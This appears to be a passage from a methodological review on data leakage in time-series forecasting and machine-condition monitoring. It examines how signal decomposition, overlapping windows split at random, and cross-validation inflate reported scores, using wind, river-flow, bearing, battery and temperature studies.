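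Singular spectrum analysis seemed to remove more than 99% of the squared error when there was leakage. Once the leakage was removed, all three decomposition methods did worse than repeating the last wind speed. Leak-free decomposition also had a higher percentage error than the plain LSTM in all 18 comparisons, which covered six datasets and three methods.

Jiang and colleagues also added the components of the empirical mode decomposition one at a time. Most of the false improvement came from the fastest component. This makes sense for a one-step-ahead forecast, because the slower components hardly change in one step, so nearly all of the change comes from the fastest one.

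Their experiment has the same weakness as the SaskPower test, because they calculated the training components from the entire training period. It therefore shows that leakage explains the very good scores, but not whether a better-trained model could benefit from decomposition.

### Wavelets and variational mode decomposition

Methods that do not rely on peaks and troughs have the same problem. The *empirical wavelet transform* divides the frequencies in a series into bands, with boundaries midway between the strongest peaks of the spectrum, and filters out one component per band. Nikseresht (2025), in *Tourist arrival forecasting with game-theoretic social influence weighting and deep learning*, proves that these filters are two-sided whenever there are at least two bands. Each component is a weighted sum of the original values,

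c(t) = Σ g(τ) x(t − τ)

where τ runs over all positive and negative whole numbers. The lemma states that g(τ) = g(−τ) and that g(τ) is not zero for some positive τ. A value τ steps in the future therefore gets exactly the same weight as the value τ steps in the past.

The transform multiplies each frequency by a real number between 0 and 1 and does not shift it in time, so its filter must be symmetric around the present. A symmetric filter that uses no future values also uses no past values, so it only multiplies the current value by a constant. This treats all frequencies alike, so separating them into bands with a symmetric filter requires future values. The centred moving average is the simplest filter of this kind.

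Some wavelet methods avoid the problem by using only past values. Quilty and Adamowski proposed one for hydrological forecasting in 2018. The filters then lack data at the start of the record instead of the end, and the forecaster discards the affected values. Zuo and colleagues confirmed that adding new data left the existing components unchanged. Discarding values can remove much of a short series. With four levels of decomposition and a filter of length 20, the forecaster loses (2⁴ − 1)(20 − 1) + 1 = 286 of the 792 monthly values in the Wei River record.

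*Variational mode decomposition* looks for K components that each stay within a narrow band around a centre frequency and together add up to the series. The analyst chooses K and a second setting that controls how strongly the method penalises wide bands. The method solves for every value of every component at once, so a new reading can change any of these values. Zuo and colleagues decomposed the Wei River record up to November 2018, then added December and repeated the calculation. The components changed markedly near the end and hardly at all elsewhere.

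### Decomposing after the split

Splitting the raw series first and decomposing the training and test parts separately can still leak future information, as Feng, Tao and colleagues (2025) point out in *VMDNet*, a paper on electricity demand. This happens if the developer decomposes the whole test part at once, because the components then depend on later test readings, just as centred averages do. It does not happen if the decomposed stretch ends at the forecast origin, as it does in their own method.

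A study of wind speeds in Saudi Arabia appears to have made this mistake while trying to avoid the better-known one. In *Wind Speed Forecasting Based on Data Decomposition and Deep Learning Models*, Aldossary, Hewahi and Alasaadi (2023) criticise earlier work for decomposing the whole series before splitting it. They split five years of hourly wind speeds from the area of the Dumat Al-Jandal wind farm into 70% for training and 30% for testing. According to their list of steps, they then decomposed the training and test signals with wavelets, removed a seasonal pattern from each component and forecast the remainder with a variant of the LSTM.

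One hour ahead, their method had an R² of 0.995, against 0.62 for the same network without decomposition. Five hours ahead, the figures were 0.97 and 0.37. The scores with decomposition resemble those of Jiang and colleagues, whose R² values for hourly wind speed were 0.97 to 1.00 with leakage and 0.82 to 0.84 without. Aldossary and colleagues mention a walk-forward technique that lets the model adapt to changes in the wind, but not in their description of the decomposition step. If they decomposed the test signal as a whole, forecasters at the wind farm could not achieve those scores.

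Data can still leak when the developer repeats the decomposition for every test value. Zuo and colleagues did this for the Wei River, and their best model combined variational mode decomposition with support vector regression. But to forecast the flow L months after month t, they seem to have decomposed the record up to month t + L, which ends with the value the model has to predict, and used the component values at month t as inputs.

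Their scores support the same conclusion. They report the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which has the same formula as R². Averaged over three stations, their model's efficiency exceeded that of ARIMA's one-month forecasts by 139% when forecasting one month ahead and by 132% when forecasting seven months ahead. The seven-month forecasts thus kept 97% of the one-month score. Since no efficiency can exceed 1, these figures imply that ARIMA's was at most 0.42. It is hard to see how past flows alone could support a seven-month forecast so much better than ARIMA's forecast for the following month. If the decomposition included the target, a longer horizon also put more future months into the decomposed record, which could explain why the score barely fell.

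### Decomposing at every forecast origin

The reliable procedure is to decompose only the data up to each row's forecast origin, including for the training rows. *Random vector functional link neural network based ensemble deep learning* (Gao, Du and colleagues, 2021) describes three ways of doing this.

In *walk-forward decomposition*, the developer decomposes the last w readings before the value to be predicted and gives the model only the most recent part of each component. For an hourly load forecast, the developer might decompose the last four weeks and pass on the last two days. *Moving-window decomposition* is the special case in which the developer decomposes only the lookback window, so the model receives every value of every component. With *padding*, a simple model first forecasts a few values beyond the end of the series, and the developer includes them in the decomposition. The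 latest real reading is then no longer at the edge, but the result depends on how accurate those forecasts are.

Decomposing a longer stretch of the series keeps the distortion at its start out of the model's inputs. A longer stretch does not remove the distortion at the recent end, because the later readings needed there do not exist yet.

In *A Novel Method Combines Moving Fronts, Data Decomposition and Deep Learning*, Niyogi (2023) repeatedly decomposes India's summer monsoon rainfall, recorded as one value per year since 1871, and keeps only the last value of each component from each calculation. Separate decompositions of the data up to 1901, 1902 and 1903 gave three visibly different curves for the same component. Niyogi stores the 1901 value from the calculation that ended in 1901, the 1902 value from the one that ended in 1902, and so on. Stored values never change, and the developer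 can split the resulting series like any other.

Zuo and colleagues strongly advise against preparing training data in this way, because it is laborious and introduces large decomposition errors. But the model will encounter those same errors in live use, so removing them from the training data only hides the problem until deployment. The labour is also less of an obstacle now. Feng and colleagues report that variational mode decomposition took an average of 1.7 milliseconds per window on their powerful graphics processors. At that speed, decomposing the windows for a year of hourly forecast origins takes about 15 seconds.

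### Does causal decomposition help?

In theory, decomposition should improve forecasts little, because the components of a window are calculated entirely from the readings in that window and contain no information that the readings lack. A sufficiently flexible model with unlimited data could learn any useful filter by itself, but real models have limited data, and ready-made components may reduce how much they have to learn. Walk-forward decomposition can also add information from older readings if the decomposed stretch is longer than the lookback window.

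The results of Gao and colleagues fit this expectation. They forecast half-hourly electricity load in five Australian states, using a separate series for each of four months in 2020. Their model was a deeper network related to the extreme learning machine, and it took the previous 48 readings as input. Adding causal wavelet components lowered its RMSE on 18 of the 20 series. The median reduction was about 2%, the largest was 10%, and the worst result was an increase of 2%. Even without decomposition, the model's RMSE was 20% to 71% lower than that of a persistence forecast.

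Nikseresht found somewhat larger gains when forecasting monthly tourist arrivals in Hong Kong from five markets. At each forecast origin, the procedure decomposed only the data up to that month, using frequency bands fixed in advance from the training period. The wavelet components reduced the relative error in all 30 comparisons, by 3% to 11%. However, the full model's overall accuracy needs independent confirmation. Its average error one month ahead was 0.3% to 0.7%, whereas an earlier study of four of these markets, over a different test period, reported errors of 3% to 8%.

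VMDNet, the method of Feng and colleagues, uses moving-window decomposition. It splits each window of 336 hours (two weeks) into components and processes each component in its own branch of a neural network. With such short windows, the third component of one window may have a different frequency from the third component of the next, so the network also receives each component's centre frequency.

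Feng and colleagues tested the model on hourly demand in Poland, New England and New South Wales from January 2021 to June 2024, with horizons of 96, 192 and 336 hours. It had the lowest errors in eight of the nine combinations and came second in the other. The margins were sometimes small. For Poland at 192 hours, its mean squared error was 0.217, against 0.222 for the next best model, and repeated runs of either model varied by more than this difference. All six competitors were recent machine-learning models. The comparison did not include a seasonal naive forecast, an obvious baseline for series with such strong daily and weekly cycles.

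To isolate the effect of decomposition, Feng and colleagues removed it and forecast Polish demand 336 hours ahead from the raw readings. The mean squared error rose 8%, from 0.231 to 0.249, which is about 4% in RMSE. Removing it also removed the separate branches, so the increase doesn't measure the effect of decomposition alone. Two other variants kept the decomposition but merged the components before the final stage. Their errors were 0.274 and 0.287, both worse than with no decomposition. Merging may have discarded useful information, but the result still suggests that any benefit depends heavily on how the network uses the components.

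The studies that prepared every row causally report modest gains, while Safari and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues, who trained on components calculated with hindsight, report losses. The difference in training is a plausible explanation, but not the only one, because the studies also used different decomposition methods, models and data. A direct test would repeat the SaskPower experiment with a fourth version, in which the developer also decomposes each training row at its own forecast origin.

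The size of a reported gain can indicate leakage. Leakage lowered the RMSE by 44% to 61% in the SaskPower tests and by 54% to 95% in the wind-speed tests of Jiang and colleagues. None of the credible causal gains comes near that range. A gain much larger than the credible ones therefore calls for a close look at the inputs, even if the developer has taken precautions against leakage.

Niyogi's rainfall forecasts are an example. The stored components are causal, yet the model had an R² of 0.95 for 2000 to 2022, on a series in which Niyogi found almost no correlation between one year and the next. One possible explanation is that the inputs for each year included that year's own components. These add up to the year's rainfall, so a model that received them would only have to add them. The description of the inputs does not rule this out. For a version without yearly retraining, which reached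 0.90, Niyogi acknowledges that the result was not a true forecast, because the rainfall and its components were already known.

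## A NASA bearing test: overlapping windows divided at random

Smoothing and decomposition can leak future readings into a model's inputs. Even without this leak, the test score can be misleading if the developer cuts a recording into overlapping windows and divides them at random between training and testing. The clearest measurements of this effect come from fault diagnosis and life estimation, where models use a window of sensor readings to identify a machine's condition or estimate how long it will last, rather than predict the next readings.

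One public dataset, listed in NASA's *IMS Bearings* (2023), comes from a University of Cincinnati test rig with four bearings on one shaft. A motor turned the shaft at constant speed until enough metal debris had collected on a magnetic plug to suggest that a bearing was about to fail. According to *Ims*, a programmers' guide to the data, the dataset covers three such tests, and each file contains about one second of vibration, or 20,480 readings.

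### Windows that are almost copies

Analysts often reduce each file to a few summary figures, such as the average strength of the vibration, so a whole test becomes a table with one row per file. The second test has 984 files, according to IEEE DataPort. With windows of 30 rows and a stride of one, this test gives 955 windows, and neighbouring windows share 29 of their 30 rows. In general, neighbouring windows share a fraction (L − s)/L of their rows, where L is the window length and s is the stride.

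As with single readings, a random split leaves most test windows with a close neighbour in the training set. If 70% of the windows go to training, 91% of test windows (1 − 0.3²) have at least one immediate neighbour there, and about 99% share at least 28 rows with a training window.

Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of stride in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*. Their models located a person in a mine from the magnetic field recorded by a smartphone. They scored the models by precision, which is the share of predictions of a given location that are correct, averaged over all locations. With random splits and otherwise identical settings, raising the stride from 2 to 20 readings lowered precision by a median of 0.042, and raising it from 2 to 100 lowered it by 0.256. Not all of this loss comes from removing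 near-copies, because a stride of 100 also leaves a fiftieth as many training windows as a stride of 2.

The team then compared 112 settings under different splits. Median precision was 0.992 with a random split, 0.797 on a phone not used in training, and 0.532 when the person carrying the phone was also new. The random split was also a poor way to choose a model. Among the 83 settings that scored above 0.95 on it, those with higher scores tended to do worse on the new phone and with the new person (rank correlations of −0.56 and −0.65).

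### One network, four ways of dividing the data

In July 2026, a research group working on predictive maintenance tested how different ways of splitting the Cincinnati bearing data affect results. The group used 3,999 rows from a single run, windows of 30 rows and four classes, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. It trained the same neural network, with about 472,000 parameters, on each split.

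| Division of the data | Test accuracy | Standard deviation over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Rows shuffled, then cut into windows | 21.7% | single run |
| Overlapping windows split at random | 99.9% | 0.2 |
| 16 contiguous chunks, each assigned whole | 13.0% | 26.1 |
| 44 contiguous chunks, each assigned whole | 30.0% | 15.5 |

In the first version, each window contained 30 rows from scattered moments of the run, so the network had no sequence to learn from and did no better than guessing. In the second, the group cut the windows in the correct order with a stride of one, then divided them at random. This produced the near-copies described above and an almost perfect score.

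The group's remedy was to divide the run into longer stretches before cutting any windows:

1. Sort the rows by machine and time, and cut them into contiguous chunks several times as long as a window.
2. Give each chunk the label that most of its rows have.
3. Assign whole chunks at random, 70% to training and 15% each to validation and testing, keeping the mix of labels similar.
4. Cut windows only within chunks.
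5. Calculate the scaling of the inputs from the training windows and apply it unchanged to the others.

No row can then appear in both the training and the test set. But the first attempt used chunks of eight windows, which gave only 16 chunks. The test set received two or three of them, too few to represent four classes properly, and some classes were missing from the validation or test set. The reported mean, range and standard deviation imply that four of the five runs scored 0% and the fifth about 65%. A network scores 0% if it always predicts a class that the test set lacks.

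Shortening the chunks to three windows, or 90 rows, gave 44 chunks and put every class in every subset. The reported figures imply that the five runs then scored 20%, 20%, 20%, 30% and 60%.

### What the 30% is worth

A score of 99.9% was easy to reach because of how the group labelled the data. They based each row's label on its position in the run, using thresholds to separate earlier stages from later ones. In a single run with four classes, the label changes only three times. A model that copies the label of the most similar training window will therefore be wrong only for a few windows near those changes, and it needs no knowledge of bearing wear. The bearings may also have run for long periods without measurable change. In that case, the thresholds gave different labels to physically similar stretches, which a model could hardly tell apart without near-copies in the training set.

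The chunked test is stricter, but still easier than live use in one respect. Adjacent chunks have no gap between them, and about nine in ten test chunks border a training chunk. The network can therefore learn from rows just before and just after the stretch it is tested on, including rows closer to the failure, whereas in live use it would have only the earlier rows.

Even with this advantage, the network averaged only 30%. The 99.9% was therefore no evidence that the network could recognise the stage of wear in an unfamiliar stretch of the run. But the 70-point difference may not be due to leakage alone. The group says it changed only how it split the data, yet its random split used a stride of one, while its listed setting for chunked bearing data is a stride of five. These strides give roughly 2,800 and 368 training windows respectively, before the group added artificial examples to balance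 the classes. The group also finalised its training procedure only after these tests.

Bearing wear may still be detectable despite the 30% score. The network also had to estimate remaining life, and the group chose which version to keep using only the error on that estimate. In the final experiments, classification accuracy on the validation set collapsed within five passes through the training data, and the procedure did not guard against this. More careful training or data from more bearings might improve the result. The experiment used a single run on one rig, so it cannot show how the network would perform on another machine.

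The standard deviation of 15.5 points also understates the uncertainty, because all five runs used the same split and differed only in the randomness of training. The smallest class in the test set had as few as 12 windows, about as many as one chunk provides. *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests* (2026) notes that a 75% overlap produces about four times as many test rows as no overlap, but not four times as many independent tests. In the group's final experiments, the 84 test windows came from about seven stretches of one run.

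The procedure can also mix data from different machines when a table contains more than one. The group also applied it to simulated turbofan engines, with an accuracy of 84.1%. It sorts the rows by engine but does not stop a chunk or window from running from one engine into the next, and the published counts suggest that many did. The table has 20,631 rows from 100 engines. Cutting it every 150 rows, regardless of engine, gives exactly the 137 chunks reported. Taking 120 windows from each chunk, and 201 from the longer last one, also gives the exact sizes of all three subsets.

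If the group did cut the data this way, about one window in seven combines the last cycles of one engine with the first cycles of another. Any engine that ran for more than 150 cycles is also spread across at least two chunks, which can end up on opposite sides of the split. The 84.1% therefore does not measure accuracy on unseen engines.

### Recognising the bearing instead of the fault

A random split can mislead even when the windows share no rows. Each bearing has its own vibration pattern, so if all training recordings of one bearing are labelled "inner-ring fault", a model can predict that label by recognising the bearing.

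Holding out whole bearings prevents this but leaves fewer for training, so the score could be lower just because the model is less well trained. In *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025) separated the two explanations by keeping the trained model fixed and changing only the test set. They used recordings from Paderborn University in Germany of healthy bearings and bearings damaged on the inner or outer ring.

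The measure was the AUROC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen signal with a given fault higher than one without it. Guessing gives 50%. The table shows the average over both fault types for three inputs: the raw vibration, its frequency spectrum, and its envelope spectrum, which brings out the repeated impacts of a damaged bearing.

| Test signals | Raw vibration | Frequency spectrum | Envelope spectrum |
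|---|---|---|---|
| Bearings not used in training | 54% | 61% | 77% |
| Training bearings at a new speed or load | 87% | 92% | 88% |
| Training bearings, repeat measurement | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Held-back end of the training recordings | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The last row shows results on the final quarter of each recording, which the team had removed before training. These signals share no readings with the training signals, yet the model scored almost perfectly on them, so a stride as long as the window would not have fixed the problem. The leaky tests also hid most of the advantage of the envelope spectrum, which was 23 points better than raw vibration on new bearings but only about one point better on repeat measurements.

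In a dataset from the University of Ottawa, each bearing appears in healthy, slightly damaged and badly damaged condition. Adding signals from the training bearings to the test set raised the AUROC by only 3 to 6 points, probably because recognising a bearing is less useful for predicting its label when that label changes over time. Recognising the bearing is also less useful in the Cincinnati run, where the label leaked through the similarity of neighbouring moments.

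Plants usually replace a bearing once they have recorded and identified a fault in it, so Vieira and colleagues recommend testing on bearings absent from training. Testing at a new load on a bearing used in training is easier, and would be valid if the plant intended to keep using that bearing.

This is still uncommon. Of the 18 papers from 2025 that they examined, eight split the data at random, nine split them by operating condition such as load or speed, and one gave no details. All but one of the 18 reported results above 97%. *Impact of Data Leakage in Vibration Signals Used for Bearing Fault Diagnosis* had earlier reviewed 55 studies that used the Paderborn data and found that only six dealt with the problem properly.

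### Battery cells

Battery health estimates can be inflated in the same way. *Charging Phase Health Indicators for Battery State-of-Health Estimation* (Le and Nguyen, 2026) uses four NASA cells to estimate remaining capacity as a percentage of nominal capacity. Each row of data describes one charging cycle, so the rows do not overlap, but a cell changes little from one cycle to the next.

They first shuffled all 623 cycles and divided them into five parts, each of which served once as the test set. With this split, four models had RMSEs of 2.1 to 2.3 percentage points. They then trained on three cells and tested on the fourth, repeating this for each cell, and the RMSEs rose to between 4.6 and 5.1 points. The RMSE of one model, LightGBM, rose from 2.30 to 4.63.

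The second test also has one cell fewer to train on, the complication that Vieira and colleagues avoided. With only four cells, the error depends heavily on which one is held out, ranging from 3.3 to 6.4 points in the detailed results for LightGBM. Even so, a battery manager who expected an error of about 2 points on a new cell would probably see a larger one.

*MagBridge-Battery* (Gunasekar and Rangarajan, 2026) provides two splits of its 6,760 synthetic magnetic measurements. The recommended split keeps each cell in a single subset. The other is deliberately optimistic, with 59 cells appearing in more than one subset and 292 artificially disturbed measurements placed in different subsets from their originals. It is meant to let users measure how much a bad split inflates a score, but the paper reports no result for it.

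Even the recommended split, which holds out cells, cannot test whether a model works across differences between the magnetic patterns of real cells. The capacity labels come from many cells, but all the magnetic patterns come from scans of a single real cell.

### Splitting by machine or by time

The right split depends on which machines the model will monitor. If it will be installed on machines that supplied no training data, the developer should hold out whole machines for testing. If it will keep monitoring the machines it was trained on, the developer should train on earlier readings and test on later ones.

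A model that will be used on new machines in later years should be tested on different machines and later data. *Joint Remaining Useful Life Prediction and Capacity Estimation of Lithium-Ion Batteries* (2026) does this with one of its datasets, training on cells from two batches dated 2017 and testing on different cells from a batch dated April 2018. Platte and colleagues returned to one of their mines 34 months after recording the training data, with a new phone and a person whose recordings they had kept out of training. Of the 299 models they had trained in one setting, 95% still had a precision of at least 0.39, compared with about 0.02 for guessing. This figure covers only the 42 locations that were still accessible, so it is not directly comparable with their earlier scores.

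A chronological split does not work for classifying stages of wear from a single run to failure. Training on the first 70% of the run leaves out the last stage, which matters most. The developer needs several runs and should hold out complete ones. With the Cincinnati data, the developer could train on two of the three tests and evaluate on the third. Three runs would give only a rough estimate of performance, but it would at least be for bearings absent from training.

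Holding out one of the four bearings on the shaft would be less reliable, since a sensor can also pick up vibration from neighbouring bearings. Vieira and colleagues raise this problem for industrial plants, where records often identify the sensor but not the bearing. They suggest holding out groups of nearby sensors or, if there are enough machines, entire machines. Testing on a held-out machine is harder because it may differ in many ways from those used in training, but a model intended for new machines will face the same differences.

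### Why the overlap matters for forecasts

Forecasting has the same problem, because neighbouring windows also have neighbouring targets. In the compressor example, a random split may put the 14:00 forecast of the 14:30 temperature in the test set and the pairs from 13:59 and 14:01 in the training set. The targets of those two pairs are the temperatures at 14:29 and 14:31.

A flexible model can match a test window to the two similar training windows and interpolate between their targets instead of predicting 30 minutes ahead. If the temperature follows a random walk whose one-minute steps have a standard deviation of 0.1 °C, the best genuine forecast 30 minutes ahead has an RMSE of 0.55 °C. Averaging the two neighbouring targets gives an RMSE of only 0.07 °C, and would give the same RMSE for a three-hour horizon.

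Few models memorise their training data this precisely, so the gain in practice is usually smaller. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) still found lower forecast errors when the windows were built before the data were divided for ten-fold validation. Splitting the readings by time before building the windows avoids the problem.

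## A daily temperature series: when the size of the leak depends on window length, horizon and validation method

Building windows before splitting the data can inflate a forecast score by a fifth or leave it unchanged, depending on the test. Salma Albelali and Moataz Ahmed measured this in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*. They used 1,462 daily mean temperatures from January 2013 onwards rather than machine data. The series has a strong yearly cycle and a standard deviation of 7.35 °C. Their model was an LSTM with 64 units (about 17,000 parameters) that took only past temperatures as input.

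They prepared the data in two ways. In the *windows-first* version, they cut the whole series into input-target pairs and then divided the pairs between training and testing. In the *split-first* version, they divided the days and then cut pairs within each part. They combined each version with three validation schemes:

- a chronological split with 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing
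- a chronological split with 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing
- 10-fold cross-validation on consecutive blocks

In *k-fold cross-validation*, the developer divides the data into k parts, called folds, and trains k models. Each model is tested on one fold after training on all the others, so every observation is used for testing once. With ten folds, each fold here had about 146 days.

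The lookback window was 10 days for forecasts one, two and three days ahead. For one-day forecasts, Albelali and Ahmed also tried windows of 3 and 7 days. They ran every combination ten times from different random starting weights and summarised the effect as the *RMSE gain*:

RMSE gain = 100% × (RMSE split first − RMSE windows first) / RMSE split first

A positive gain means that building the windows first made the error look smaller.

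| Window (days) | Days ahead | Gain, 80/20 split | Gain, 70/10/20 split | Gain, 10-fold | 10-fold RMSE, split first | 10-fold RMSE, windows first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.2% | 4.6% | 4.8% | 1.73 | 1.65 |
| 7 | 1 | 2.3% | 2.8% | 7.2% | 1.76 | 1.63 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.2% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 1.94 | 1.86 |
| 10 | 2 | −2.5% | 1.6% | 19.3% | 2.09 | 1.68 |
| 10 | 3 | 2.6% | 5.0% | 20.5% | 2.89 | 2.30 |

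With a chronological split, creating the windows before splitting the data changed the error by at most 5%, and in one case increased it. With 10-fold cross-validation, it reduced the error by 4% to 7% for one-day forecasts and by about 20% for longer ones.

### Counting the windows that cross a boundary

A pair with L input days and a target h days after the last of them spans L + h days, so at a stride of one day, L + h − 1 pairs straddle a given boundary. With a 10-day window, 10 of about 1,450 pairs straddle it when the forecast is one day ahead, and 12 when it is three days ahead.

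The 80/20 split has one boundary between training and test data, with 10 to 12 pairs straddling it. In 10-fold cross-validation, the first and last blocks each have one boundary with the training data, and the other eight have two. That makes 18 boundaries and 180 to 216 straddling pairs over the ten rounds.

Many of these pairs are harmless. The first windows in a test period include training days, but a forecaster in live use would have those readings too. With a single chronological split and a one-day horizon, this is the only overlap at the boundary, so the windows-first version has no leak. At longer horizons, the last few training targets date from after the first test origin. *4Cast Lab* (2026), which describes an open-source forecasting application, gives their number as h − 1, and the application lets users remove those rows. For three-day forecasts, only two of more than a thousand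 training pairs are affected, so the tiny gains on the 80/20 split are expected.

Cross-validation differs at the other end of a test block, where training data resume. The first training windows after the block contain, as inputs, temperatures that the model has to predict in the test. This affects the last L + h − 1 forecasts in nine of the ten blocks. At three days ahead, that is 108 of 1,450 forecasts, or about 7%.

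Training on later data is unavoidable in cross-validation, as Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, proves with a simple inequality:

α + β ≤ 1 + Λ

Here α is the smallest share of the series used for training in any round, β is the share that serves as test data at some point, and Λ is the largest share used for training that comes after a test point. If a scheme never trains on later data, Λ is zero. All training data for the earliest test day then comes before that day, and all test data comes from that day onwards, so α + β cannot exceed 1. The 80/20 split reaches this limit exactly. Ten-fold cross-validation has α = 0.9 and β = 1, and the model tested on the first block trains entirely on later data, so Λ must be at least 0.9.

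Li also shows that the harm depends on how close the later training data are to the test point, not on how much of them there is. In a series of 3,000 white-noise values, the target is the sum of the next 20 values, which nobody can forecast, and the inputs are four smoothed averages of past values. The model finds the training row with the most similar inputs and copies its target. The correlation between forecasts and outcomes was 0.318 with five shuffled folds and 0.004 with five consecutive blocks, although both train on the same amount of later data. Shuffling puts a near-copy of almost every test row in the training data, whereas blocks do so only for rows at their edges. When Li left out all training rows within two steps of each test row, the false correlation fell from 0.34 to 0.13. Leaving out those within ten steps reduced it to 0.01.

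Albelali and Ahmed report a similar comparison from their preliminary runs, in which they always built the windows first. After 50 passes through the training data, the 10-fold RMSE was 1.85 with the data in order and 1.67 in the runs labelled random, about 10% lower.

### Is a 20% gain plausible?

The number of straddling windows explains why cross-validation is more exposed to leakage than a chronological split, but it cannot explain a gain of 20%. If all 108 affected forecasts were perfect, and their errors would otherwise have been of typical size, the mean squared error would fall by 7.4% and the RMSE by 3.8%. Across the five settings, the same calculation gives upper limits of 0.9% to 3.8% on the RMSE reduction, and the gain reported for 10-fold cross-validation exceeds the limit in every setting.

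The two versions also differ in their test data, because splitting first removes the pairs that straddle a boundary and leaves 1,342 three-day forecasts instead of 1,450. This difference cannot explain the gap either. Even if all 108 missing forecasts had been perfect, removing them would have raised the RMSE from 2.30 to only 2.39, which is still well below 2.89.

A fault in the split-first version may have raised its error. In eight of the ten rounds, the training days come from two stretches, one before the test block and one after it. If the code joined these stretches before cutting windows, 10 to 12 training pairs per round would contain a jump of about five months, from one season to another. Albelali and Ahmed do not describe how they handled this. A positive RMSE gain could therefore come from this fault as well as from a leak that lowered the other version's error.

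Some of the figures are also unstable. At two days ahead, the RMSE had a standard deviation of 0.47 across the ten split-first runs, compared with 0.01 for the windows-first runs. One failed run with an RMSE of about 3.4, among nine near 1.94, would produce the reported mean and standard deviation. Without that run, the gain would be 13% rather than 19%. With the windows built first, the 10-fold error was lower two days ahead (1.68) than one day ahead (1.86), although the nearer day should be easier to predict.

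Other details of the experiment are unclear. Albelali and Ahmed write that the comparison used "a fixed sequence length of 10", but they report results for windows of 3, 7 and 10 days. They date the series from January 2013 to April 2017, but its 1,462 daily values, if consecutive, would end on 1 January 2017. They stopped training when the error no longer improved, but the 80/20 split has no validation set for measuring that error. If they used the test set, all the 80/20 scores in both versions are somewhat too good.

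The split-first version of the 10-fold test removes the overlap between windows, but nine of its ten models still train on data from after the test block, so it is not a forecasting test.

The finding for a single chronological split is sound, since the measurements agree with the count. It also seems safe to say that building windows before splitting lowered the 10-fold error, since the error fell in all five settings by more than the usual variation between runs. But it is unclear how much of that reduction is due to leakage. The results do not show that longer windows reduce the leak, because the gains at the one-day horizon were 4.8%, 7.2% and 3.7% for windows of 3, 7 and 10 days, and a longer window creates more straddling pairs. There are theoretical reasons to expect more leakage at longer horizons, but the 20% figure is not a sound basis for correcting another study's score, because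 it comes from one series and one network.

### When ordinary cross-validation is valid

Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, provided the theory behind the exception, mentioned earlier, that allows ordinary cross-validation of some time series. It applies to purely autoregressive models, whose only inputs are past values of the series they predict:

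y(t) = f[y(t−1), …, y(t−p)] + e(t)

Here f is the pattern to be learned, p is the number of past values, and e(t) is the error, the part of today's value that the past does not determine. If the errors are unrelated to one another, the training rows help the model estimate f but contain almost no information about the test row's e(t). Overlapping inputs then do little harm, even if some training rows come after the test row.

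The condition fails if the model leaves out a relevant input. Suppose a compressor's temperature depends on the last ten readings and the model receives only two. Its errors will then be correlated, so the neighbouring rows contain information about the error in the test row, and the cross-validated score will be too good. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend using the Ljung–Box test to check the errors on held-out data for correlation across different lags. If the errors are correlated, the developer should improve the model, for example by adding more past values, before relying on cross-validation. They also say that ordinary cross-validation is usually unsuitable for recurrent networks that carry an internal state along the whole series. An LSTM whose state is reset for each window of ten readings is closer to the autoregressive case.

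Forecasting more than one step ahead breaks the condition even for a perfect model. In a random walk, the error of a three-day forecast is the sum of three daily shocks, and forecasts made on successive days share two of them. For forecasts h days ahead, errors d days apart therefore have a correlation of 1 − d/h when d is below h, the same formula as for moving averages of noise. The correlation between errors on successive days is 0 for one-day forecasts, 0.5 for two-day forecasts and 0.67 for three-day forecasts.

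Hansen (2010) showed in *Multi-Step Forecast Model Selection* that, for linear models, the usual selection methods, including leave-one-out cross-validation, penalise extra parameters too lightly when h is greater than 1. In the most extreme case in Hansen's example, the penalty should be h times as large. Developers who rely on these methods will therefore tend to choose models that are too complicated. Hansen proposed leaving out every observation less than h steps from the one being predicted, which makes the estimate of forecast error approximately unbiased.

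This suggests that the leak in the temperature experiment should grow with the horizon. But with consecutive blocks, few test forecasts have a training target that close, so this does not explain the size of the jump either.

Even the one-step case is disputed. Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, argues that some bias remains even when past errors do not help predict the next one. The error e(t) is part of y(t), and y(t) is an input to the following rows. Those rows are in the training set when row t is tested, so the fitted model depends slightly on e(t), which is also part of the value it is tested on. The bias disappears as the series gets longer, but it can differ between models and so change which one scores best. Lusompa proves that the bias exists in general but does not estimate its size. The objection matters most for short series,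 where Hewamalage and colleagues prefer cross-validation.

Tests on real series have produced conflicting results. Bergmeir and colleagues found that k-fold cross-validation compared favourably with testing on the end of the series. Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, compared the methods on 62 real-world series and found that those that kept the data in time order estimated later performance most accurately. Their experiments also suggest that cross-validation works for stationary series, so the disagreement is mostly about how often real series are stationary. A gap around the test data does not solve the problem of non-stationarity. Li points out that training on later data exposes a model to the conditions in which it is tested, which never happens in live use.

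For a machine that wears out or a plant that changes its operating pattern, a chronological test is therefore the safer choice, as long as the test period is representative. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026) advises reserving a full year if possible, so that the test includes every season. The 80/20 split of the temperature series reserves only 292 days. If no days are missing from the record, the test starts in mid-March and contains almost no late-winter weather. The 10-fold test covers the entire series, which is another reason not to compare the two RMSEs directly.

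### Normalising before splitting

Some forms of leakage hardly affect the score. One is normalising a dataset before splitting it, which textbooks routinely warn against. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) measured the effect on 2,047 tabular datasets with a binary outcome. Roth ran the same 5-fold cross-validation twice on each dataset, once with the normalisation fitted on all the rows and once with it fitted on the training rows only. The average difference in AUROC was 0.000 for both logistic regression and random forests.

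The effect was small even with little data. In a separate experiment on smaller samples, normalising first raised the AUROC by 0.005 with 50 rows and by no more than 0.001 with 500 or more. Trying ten model configurations on the test data and reporting the best one raised the AUROC by 0.040 on the full datasets. Using the test data to decide when to stop training, which may have happened in the temperature experiment, raised it by 0.008.

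The result on normalisation makes sense because, when rows are independent and the folds are random, the training rows have nearly the same mean and standard deviation as the whole dataset. For random forests, the result is almost guaranteed. Each decision tree splits the data by whether a value is above or below a threshold, and rescaling a column moves the threshold along with the values.

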